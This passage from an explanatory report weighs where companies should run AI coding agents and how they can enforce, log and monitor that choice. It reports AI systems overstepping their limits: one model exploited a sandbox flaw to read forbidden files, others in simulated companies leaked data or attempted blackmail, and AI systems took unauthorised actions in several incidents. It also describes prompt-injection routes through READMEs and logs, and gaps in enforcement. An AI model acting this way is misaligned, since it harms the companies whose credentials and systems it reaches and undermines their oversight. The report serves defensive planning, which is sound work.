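The losses per hijack are invented. A hijack costs $100,000 on the unsandboxed laptop, mostly for investigating everything the credentials could open, $10,000 in the limited cloud session, and $50,000 in the session on the company network. For the sandboxed laptop, suppose that the classifier lets one upload in six through. That is roughly its miss rate for overeager actions, and its miss rate for a deliberate attack may be higher or lower. The average loss from stolen credentials is then about $17,000,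 and repairing the project brings the total to about $20,000.

| Placement | Sessions a year | Chance of hijack per session | Hijacks a year | Loss per hijack | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, no sandbox | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Laptop, sandbox at defaults | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Cloud, limited network | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
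| Cloud, limited network, mostly unattended | 50,000 | 0.04% | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Cloud on the company network | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cloud on the company network, mostly unattended | 50,000 | 0.04% | 20 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

With the same number of sessions, hijacks do the least damage in limited cloud sessions. But companies rarely keep the number of sessions the same when they move agents to the cloud. A developer can start several at once and close the laptop, and a schedule or a new issue can start more. The chance of hijack may also rise, because agents that answer issues read more text from strangers and nobody is watching to interrupt them. Jha and colleagues note that once people review only the finished result, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. In the example, five times as many sessions and twice the chance of hijack cancel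 out the tenfold reduction in loss per hijack.

The number of cloud sessions at which the two places cost the same is:

break-even cloud sessions = laptop sessions × (laptop loss ÷ cloud loss) × (laptop chance ÷ cloud chance)

A company that runs 10,000 sessions a year on unsandboxed laptops could run 100,000 in the limited cloud with the same expected damage if the chance of hijack is the same, or 50,000 if it doubles. Compared with 10,000 sessions on sandboxed laptops, the numbers are 20,000 and 10,000, so if unattended work doubles the chance of hijack, moving the same sessions to the limited cloud doesn't reduce the expected damage. If the cloud sessions run on the company network, the numbers compared with sandboxed laptops fall to 4,000 and 2,000.

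The dollar totals mean little because the success rate is so uncertain. At 0.1%, the unsandboxed laptops would cost $10,000 a year, and at the newer attacker's 56.87% they would cost about $5.7 million. The break-even point is more reliable because the success rate cancels out if both places use the same model and agent software and people intervene equally often. If the agent software differs, the rate doesn't cancel out, and the elevenfold increase in GLM-4.7's success rate in OpenHands would more than offset the cloud's tenfold advantage.

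The ratio between the two losses matters most, and it varies from company to company. If the most valuable thing Ines can reach is the source code in this one repository, the attacker takes it in either place, and the ratio falls towards one. If her laptop holds keys to the live payment system, the ratio could be far more than ten. A company can also change the ratio by restricting what sandboxed commands can read or which domains a cloud session can contact.

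The damage can be estimated the same way when a model misbehaves without an attacker. For example, an outside tester caught Fable 5.1 exploiting a sandbox flaw to read files it was not meant to access.

The formula counts the damage from each hijack separately, but hijacks can come in clusters. A poisoned guide in a shared repository can reach every session that works on that repository in the same week. In the cloud, the estimate probably overstates the damage from a cluster, because stealing the same payment key 20 times doesn't do 20 times the damage. On laptops, each developer holds different credentials, so every new victim adds to the damage.

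An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Theft of the npm token on Ines's laptop could do far more than $100,000 of damage, because it would affect everyone who uses her packages. A company might reasonably accept more frequent small incidents in the cloud to avoid that theft.

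## How do organisations decide where agents may run, and how do they enforce it?

A company's decision about where to run agents depends on more than the expected loss from hijacking. A bank may have to keep its code on its own servers even if a vendor's cloud would be safer, and a start-up may have nobody to run servers. A company also rarely needs to run every task in the same place. The same developer might use an agent to fix a public code library and then to investigate a failed payment, and an attacker who hijacked the agent would gain far more from the second task.

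### What to weigh

Agents that read untrusted input are better run on a throwaway machine. If strangers can write the issues, web pages or package notes that an agent reads, the company should plan for a hijack and keep valuable credentials off the machine. Checking the agent's tools isn't enough, because, as Anthropic points out, a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still bring a README containing malicious instructions into the model's input. One argument for working locally is that a company can read the code of a tool installed on its own machine and keep it at a known version, while the operator of a hosted tool can change it after the company has approved it.

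A task that needs internal systems is better suited to a machine that the company runs close to those systems. On a vendor's machine, each connection the company adds restores some of the access the agent had on a laptop. The kind of access also matters. Anthropic considers it safe to use an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can write to the live system.

Running agents on a laptop is more acceptable under close supervision, but only if the person understands the commands and isn't watching too many agents. Anthropic recommends matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do. *The Laptop Is the Wrong Place to Run Coding Agents*, an April 2026 essay from the photo-editing software company Photoroom, describes running ten to fifteen agents in parallel as very productive and "completely impossible to monitor safely".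 An expert who would catch a bad command when watching one agent may miss it when watching ten.

Laws and contracts can rule out some places for running agents altogether. Companies need to consider both where the code is stored and who receives it. A self-hosted environment keeps the working copy on the company's server, but the model vendor still receives whatever the agent reads. If a contract forbids any disclosure to outsiders, the company has to host the model itself, wherever the agent runs. Restrictions on which country the code may be in are easier to meet. Codex, for example, has a residency setting that administrators can enforce.

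Security staff usually see the most activity on company laptops, where their monitoring software already runs. On a vendor's machine, they depend on the logs the vendor provides.

Running agents on laptops is often cheaper, because the company has already bought the laptops. Remote machines cost money while they run, and a company that operates its own also pays engineers to maintain them. Photoroom says this maintenance is the main drawback of hosting its own agents.

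Convenience affects security because developers will avoid a remote machine that starts slowly or lacks their tools. Ramp, a financial technology company, built its own remote agent and required it to start as fast as a local one and need no setup, according to Modal, which supplies the sandboxes.

### A routing procedure

Legal limits and access to live systems can rule out a place, whereas cost and convenience only help a company choose among the places that remain. A company could therefore route each task in this order:

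1. Check who may receive the code. If no outsider may, use a model that the company hosts, or no agent. If the restriction covers only storage, exclude the vendor's machines.
2. List the systems and credentials the task needs, and reduce the list. Use invented data instead of real records, reading instead of writing, and one service instead of the whole network.
3. Find out who can write the text the agent will read. If outsiders can, remove either the secrets or the agent's ability to change things and send data out.
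4. Ask whether someone who understands the commands will watch the session closely. If not, exclude the laptop unless the agent runs in a virtual machine without the developer's credentials.
5. Check that security staff could reconstruct what the agent did. If they couldn't, go back to step 2 and give it less.
6. Choose the cheapest and most convenient of the remaining places.

Step 3 applies the "Rule of Two", which Microsoft recommends for build jobs. The company should reduce a task's access before choosing where to run it, because a task that seems to need the company network often needs only one service on it. If no place passes every step, a person should do the task or split it into smaller ones.

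### Three tasks through the procedure

The first example is a bug in a public repository that a stranger has reported in an issue. Anyone can read the code, so an attacker gains nothing by stealing it. The agent needs access to the repository and a package registry. Strangers write the agent's input, so the session should have no secrets, and its GitHub token should cover only that repository. With those limits, the agent can work unattended in a vendor's cloud session.

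The remaining danger is the change the agent proposes. A maintainer should read it, including any altered build files, before a build job with access to secrets runs it. GitHub helps by requiring approval before build workflows run on Copilot's pull requests, but a repository administrator can turn this requirement off, so the company should tell administrators which setting it expects.

The second task is a change to an internal service whose tests need a staging database, a copy of the live database that the team uses for testing. The company should first check whether the copy contains real customer records, as some teams' copies do. If it does, the agent needs the same precautions as it would with the live database.

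A laptop can already reach the database through its VPN, but Claude Code's command sandbox blocks most database drivers, so the developer would probably end up running the tests outside it, where they can read every key in the home directory. A company-run machine avoids this problem if it can contact only the database, an internal copy of the package registry and the model. A vendor's cloud session with a private link to that one database would also work if the company allows its code there and closes the session's other routes out. Often the easiest alternative is to start a small database with invented records inside the session and run the test against staging only after someone has reviewed the change.

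The third task is debugging a live payment service that fails now and then. Here the company should set separate permissions for reading and changing systems. Coder (2026) gives the example of an agent that can read Kubernetes logs but cannot modify the live systems. Similarly, OpenAI lets its own staff's Codex run the `get`, `describe` and `logs` functions of `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, without asking.

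Approving commands by how they start is a weak limit by itself. A rule that allows any command starting with `kubectl get` also allows `kubectl get secret`, which prints stored passwords if the developer's account may read them. The account's permissions therefore matter more than the list of approved commands.

Live logs also contain text from strangers. A customer can type an instruction into a name field, and the service may copy it into an error message. Tests by Fu and colleagues showed that agents may follow instructions they find in logs. An agent that reads live logs combines untrusted input with sensitive data, so it should have no way to send data anywhere except to the model. The company could run it on its own server under a separate read-only account that expires within hours. An engineer would watch it, and any fix would go through the normal release process. During an outage,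 an engineer without such a server can paste the relevant log lines into an agent that has no access to the live system. This is slower, but the agent sees only the lines the engineer picked.

### What companies do with their own agents

Photoroom decided to move its coding agents off developers' laptops because the agents had become good. They take a ticket, plan the work, write code and tests, run reviewing agents and open a pull request. People had reviewed and merged hundreds of these pull requests. Developers then wanted to run many agents at once, and they gradually loosened the permission settings on their laptops by approving recurring commands and adding tools. Photoroom also worries about models that misbehave without an attacker. It cites experiments in which models in simulated companies sometimes leaked information or attempted blackmail, though it concedes that those scenarios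 were contrived.

Its plan is to use remote containers in which agents may do anything, with few credentials, connectors and internal systems and a restricted network. It compared three ways to get there:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | The company controls the network, the logins and where data is stored | The company has to secure and maintain it |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Network rules are separate from credentials, which each session receives at its start | Moving to another vendor later may mean rewriting a lot |
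| OpenAI's Codex cloud | Quickest to start using | Permissions apply to a whole workspace more than to each task |

The comparison dates from before OpenAI rebuilt Codex Cloud in September. The essay also sets out a direction but has no results yet, so it isn't evidence that incidents fell after the move.

Stripe, the payments company, has more experience with remote agents. Stripe's *Minions* reports that people merge more than 1,300 pull requests a week written entirely by its in-house agents, called minions. Minions run on "devboxes", remote machines on Amazon's cloud that Stripe had built for its human engineers before coding agents existed. An engineer may have half a dozen at a time, often one for each task. Stripe keeps a pool ready with the code already copied, so a new one is available in about ten seconds.

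The devboxes sit in a test environment without real customer data, live services or open internet access. Stripe therefore lets minions run every command without asking, because a mistake can damage only one devbox. Minions also use an internal tool service with nearly 500 tools, but each gets only a small selection by default, and further controls stop destructive actions. After at most two rounds of automated tests, a person takes over the branch. Some work remains on laptops. Stripe also gives its engineers Cursor and Claude Code for work that a person directs, though most of its human-written code already comes from editors connected to devboxes.

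Ramp gives its coding agent, Inspect, broader access than Stripe gives its agents. According to InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026), Inspect produces about 30% of the merged pull requests in the company's main repositories. It runs in virtual machines on Modal and has the same access to the development environment as Ramp's engineers, including databases and build pipelines, which helps it test its own work. But a hijacked session could reach much of what an engineer could reach for development, so Ramp relies more than Stripe does on the permissions behind each tool. Although both companies run agents on throwaway machines, an attacker would probably gain more from Ramp's.

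OpenAI lets its staff run Codex on their own computers under strict central settings. These settings require the sandbox, allow expected internet addresses, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). A second AI agent approves low-risk requests so that people see fewer prompts. Codex stores its logins in the operating system's password store, and staff must sign in through the company's account.

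OpenAI's sample settings also loosen the boundary for convenience. They let Codex write to the whole `~/development` folder, so an agent hijacked while working on one project could alter the others there. They also let it reach every address under `openai.com`. Unless OpenAI checks whose key a request carries, that might leave the same gap as in Cowork, where an attacker supplied their own key for an approved service.

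Coder, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says Anthropic's engineers run Claude Code remotely on its product. In an account of its security practice, Anthropic describes an automated review in which Claude looks for likely vulnerabilities in a project's design document and suggests fixes. A company could also decide during such a review where the project's agents may run, before anyone has set up a machine.

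### Reasons to stay on the laptop

Some work depends on files and logins that are hard to move. Haldar's *The tension between local and cloud agents* describes agents that compile daily news briefs and check a folder of earlier ones to avoid repeating a story. Others use a browser that is already signed in to everything, or log in to other computers with the developer's SSH keys. Doing this in the cloud would mean running an entire workstation there, which Haldar calls expensive and a privacy nightmare. Haldar argues for local agents only for personal work, and thinks cloud machines are right for companies' agents.

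Tailor, for one, has reached a similar view for now. Its *Sandboxes should be borrowed never owned* explains that the company's agents check their work in a signed-in browser, and that keeping such a browser session alive for every cloud container is a separate problem from starting a machine. Tailor's laptops are already paid for, so it shares a fixed pool of sandboxes on them among its agents.

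A local agent is also easier to correct because the developer can see it open the wrong file, stop it and explain what they meant. They can also run the half-finished program immediately. Photoroom sees the appeal of watching one local agent at a time, but objects that this gives up much of the gain in output. This business objection doesn't apply to a team that wants one careful assistant.

Running agents locally also avoids giving another company a copy of the code. The model's vendor sees parts of the code in either case, but a sandbox supplier holds a running copy, often with the project's secrets. In *The Best Sandbox Providers for AI Agents in 2026*, Şahin counts dozens of such suppliers, up from a few a year earlier. They include Modal, Coder, Docker, E2B and Daytona. A customer has to judge how well each supplier isolates its customers from one another, and how likely a young company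 is to survive.

Many of the published arguments for running agents remotely come from companies that sell remote machines. *Why coding agents belong in remote sandboxes*, by one such company, Superconductor, accurately lists the assets on a laptop, such as SSH keys and VPN routes. *Remote development mirage*, a sceptical post by the developer pepicrft, complains that vendors pitch remote development to managers who will never have to use it. If that is right, a company could buy the remote environment and find its developers still working on their laptops.

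12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, however, argues that guardrails on a laptop will always be temporary fixes, because an agent must read and write files to be useful and its own settings are files on the same disk. The argument is strong when the agent has no sandbox. Codex and Claude Code now keep their settings read-only for sandboxed commands, which answers part of it, and a virtual machine on the laptop answers more. These measures remove some of the convenience that made the laptop attractive, because the browser and other projects stay outside the sandbox or virtual machine.

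### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to introduce agents step by step and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Many companies already use agents for riskier tasks.

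Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more specific advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives a fuller account.

The NCSC advises companies to first decide how much independence a task needs and how much risk they accept, and to write down what the agent must never do. It distinguishes between agents that need approval for each action, agents that people monitor and can interrupt, and agents that run without human review. For risky work, it says named people should be responsible for the agent. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours, and allowing agents to run on nights and weekends only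 after the controls have been shown to work.

Agents should always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model running locally. An agent that uses a hosted model can't meet the strictest level, wherever its commands run. A similar scale for machine isolation runs from an agent working beside other programs without isolation to one on dedicated hardware.

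As Turner reports it, this advice concerns the boundary around the agent more than the machine's location. A company could follow much of it by running an agent in a strict virtual machine on a laptop, while an agent on a cloud server with an administrator's login could break most of it. The hardest requirement to meet on a laptop is that each agent have its own identity, because local agents normally use the developer's.

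### Where firms let agents run now

Surveys rarely separate local agents from cloud agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July, but it counts both kinds together.

The closest evidence is Coder's *What 100 Engineering Teams Revealed About AI Maturity* (2026), which found that nearly 80% of 100 organisations were still at the first two of five stages, code completion and local agents that a person directs. Only a small fraction had cloud agents that start in response to events. The sample is small, and it may be unusual because the organisations chose to fill in an assessment from a company that sells remote environments. The data also predates the spread of agents over the summer.

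Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) is also consistent with supervised use. It found that use of agents rose from 31% to 59% in a year, and that 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. Respondents may not count an agent that works unattended for an hour as running entirely on its own, so the 63% figure probably makes unattended work look rarer than it is.

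Control of permissions lags behind use. LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) rests on a survey of 591 engineering leaders, and LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026) gives its security figures:

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Agents can write to code repositories | 81% |
| Agents have read-only access | 7% |
| Agents can change cloud infrastructure directly | More than 25% |
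| Agents use the same credentials as human developers | Almost 25% |
| No formal policy on agents | Nearly 33% |
| Credentials rotate or expire on a schedule | 15% |
| Staff monitor for unusual agent behaviour | 14% |
| Access ends automatically when an agent no longer needs it | 10% |

Most coding work requires write access to a repository, so the 81% figure is not alarming by itself. The figures at the bottom are worrying because, if six in seven companies don't monitor for unusual behaviour, most would learn of a hijack from its consequences.

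### Settings that users cannot loosen

A policy such as "no agents with live credentials on laptops" has to be enforced. On company laptops, administrators usually start with the agent's own central settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains how these work for Codex, and its details are a guide to what to look for in other products.

Administrators can set managed defaults for Codex, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which users can't override. A sandbox rule blocks the flags that switch the sandbox off only if it is a requirement. Administrators can also require approval for certain commands and permit only listed tool servers. By default, commands can read almost the whole disk, but administrators can forbid reads of `~/.ssh` or of every `.env` file. On Windows without a Linux layer, this ban covers only Codex's own file tools, so shell commands can still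 read those files.

A requirement can depend on the machine. OpenAI's example lets Codex only read files on laptops but edit them on the company's development machines and build servers, so an organisation can set where Codex may edit with a few lines of configuration. Codex recognises the machine by its host name, which OpenAI warns against treating as proof of which device it is. A developer who can rename a laptop might therefore get permission to edit files on it.

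Codex can receive requirements from OpenAI's service when the user signs in with a business account, from a management profile on a Mac, or from a system file on the computer. If Codex can't fetch the requirements from the service and has no valid saved copy, it starts without them. A company can cover this gap by also installing baseline requirements on each computer with device-management software, which IT departments use to configure employees' machines. Codex combines the sources field by field, so the baseline still applies when the service is unreachable. A developer with administrator rights could edit the system file, which is another reason to limit those rights.

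If an employee belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching group rule. A contractor who also belongs to the engineering group could escape the contractors' restrictions if the engineering rule is listed first.

A company that wants only cloud agents can turn off local use. PromptArmor found that OpenAI enables local Codex for every new enterprise customer, and that the setting to disable it is in the workspace settings. Anthropic gives Cowork administrators a narrower control, which lets them list the folders that users may share with Cowork's virtual machine.

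One vendor's settings don't restrict another vendor's agent. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 43% of developers had two or more AI coding tools and that about half had at least one MCP server installed. Snyk sells security scanning, but the counts come from its scans. A company therefore also needs limits that apply to every program on the machine, such as firewall rules, short-lived cloud logins, and keeping live passwords off laptops.

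### Rules for cloud agents across an organisation

In the cloud, administrators can set rules for the machines as well as the software. GitHub lets the owners of an enterprise choose which organisations and repositories may use Copilot's cloud agent, and set baseline rules that each organisation can tighten. The agent's sessions run either in a lightweight cloud sandbox or on GitHub Actions, where a company can choose its own machines and connect private networks.

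GitHub recommends running the agent on GitHub's own machines, because each session then gets a fresh virtual machine. Companies that supply their own should use machines that run one job and are then deleted. An organisation can also restrict the agent to a named group of machines across all its repositories, so that no single team can run it on a forgotten server on the internal network.

Branch rules apply to Copilot as they do to people. GitHub recommends that a specific team be required to approve changes to the files that configure Copilot and its tools, because an attacker could otherwise plant instructions there for later sessions.

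Individual teams still control some settings. The steps that prepare a machine for Copilot use a separate GitHub token, and developers can override the enterprise-wide default for its permissions in their own files. GitHub can only suggest that companies encourage developers to request the minimum permissions. An automated check that rejects broader permissions would be more reliable.

Organisations can also limit network access centrally. Codex Cloud's workspace settings can cap what each team allows its environments to contact. Without such a cap, a team that allowed unrestricted internet access to get a failing test to pass would undermine the company's decision about where that code may go.

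### Giving agents their own identities

When an agent uses a developer's login, the company can't give it less access than the developer, can't cut it off without locking the developer out, and can't easily tell from a server's records whether the developer or the agent acted. The NCSC therefore asks for a unique identity for each agent, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire as soon as practical. It also suggests credential proxies.

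Few companies yet give agents their own accounts with formal rules for using them. In LeadDev's survey, a quarter had not addressed agents' identities, and 18% used separate accounts without formal rules. A separate account with broad, permanent access may even be worse than the developer's login, since nobody notices when an agent misuses it or removes it when the project ends.

Anthropic has not decided whether agents in general should be independent parties or extensions of their users, and it expects a mixture. For Cowork, it has settled the question with revocable session tokens. Independence suits an agent that works through a queue of issues at night. An agent that helps one person could reasonably act on that person's behalf, but with fewer permissions and a record showing that the agent acted.

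### What security staff can see

Companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they access and which addresses they contact. If a program behaves like malware, the software raises an alarm or stops it. When a coding agent reads a key file, the software can record that a program read the file, but not whether the user asked for this.

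OpenAI combines both kinds of information. Codex can export a log of users' requests, approvals, tool results and blocked connections. When an endpoint alert concerns Codex, an AI system reads the matching Codex log and classifies the event as expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something worth escalating. OpenAI's security staff review the result. OpenAI records its own staff's prompts for this purpose, but its sample configuration for customers leaves prompts out unless company policy allows storing them. Prompts help an investigator, but they can contain customer data or a pasted password, so the log also needs protection.

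Companies may not have complete logs of local use. PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's Compliance API, which gives companies records of their staff's use, did not cover local Codex, and that users could change the centrally supplied logging settings during a session. It suggested enforcing a logging hook through the requirements instead. OpenAI said in May that Codex activity reaches its compliance logs when staff sign in through the company workspace. A test session would show an administrator which activity is logged.

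This pairing works because Codex runs its commands directly on the laptop, where the endpoint software can see them. Companies that evaluated Cowork noticed that its virtual machine hides what runs inside it from that software. The software sees the whole virtual machine as one program, so it can't tell a harmless script from a search for passwords.

Anthropic offers event logs in a standard format for administrators to collect afterwards, and advises others who build such products to prepare early for customers' questions about monitoring. Endpoint software might stop a theft in progress, but someone reading an exported log the next morning can only work out what to revoke. A security team that must show continuous monitoring of every work computer may therefore reject Cowork, even though its isolation is stronger than a command sandbox's.

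The same trade-off appears in a vendor's cloud, where a company normally can't install its own monitoring software. It can on a server it runs itself, and for some firms that will be the strongest reason to accept the upkeep. Those firms should put the monitoring outside the container or virtual machine in which the agent works, and also record traffic through network proxies, so that a hijacked agent can't switch off the monitoring or rewrite the evidence. The NCSC recommends keeping agents' transcripts together with the records of the surrounding sandbox, and making them unchangeable where possible.

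The NCSC wants companies to be able to halt an agent immediately, and warns that killing its process may not be enough. They may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. In the cloud, administrators need to know beforehand who can end a session and whether scheduled jobs will start another. On a laptop, the company may need to use its device-management or endpoint software to take the computer off the network, which also stops the developer's other work.
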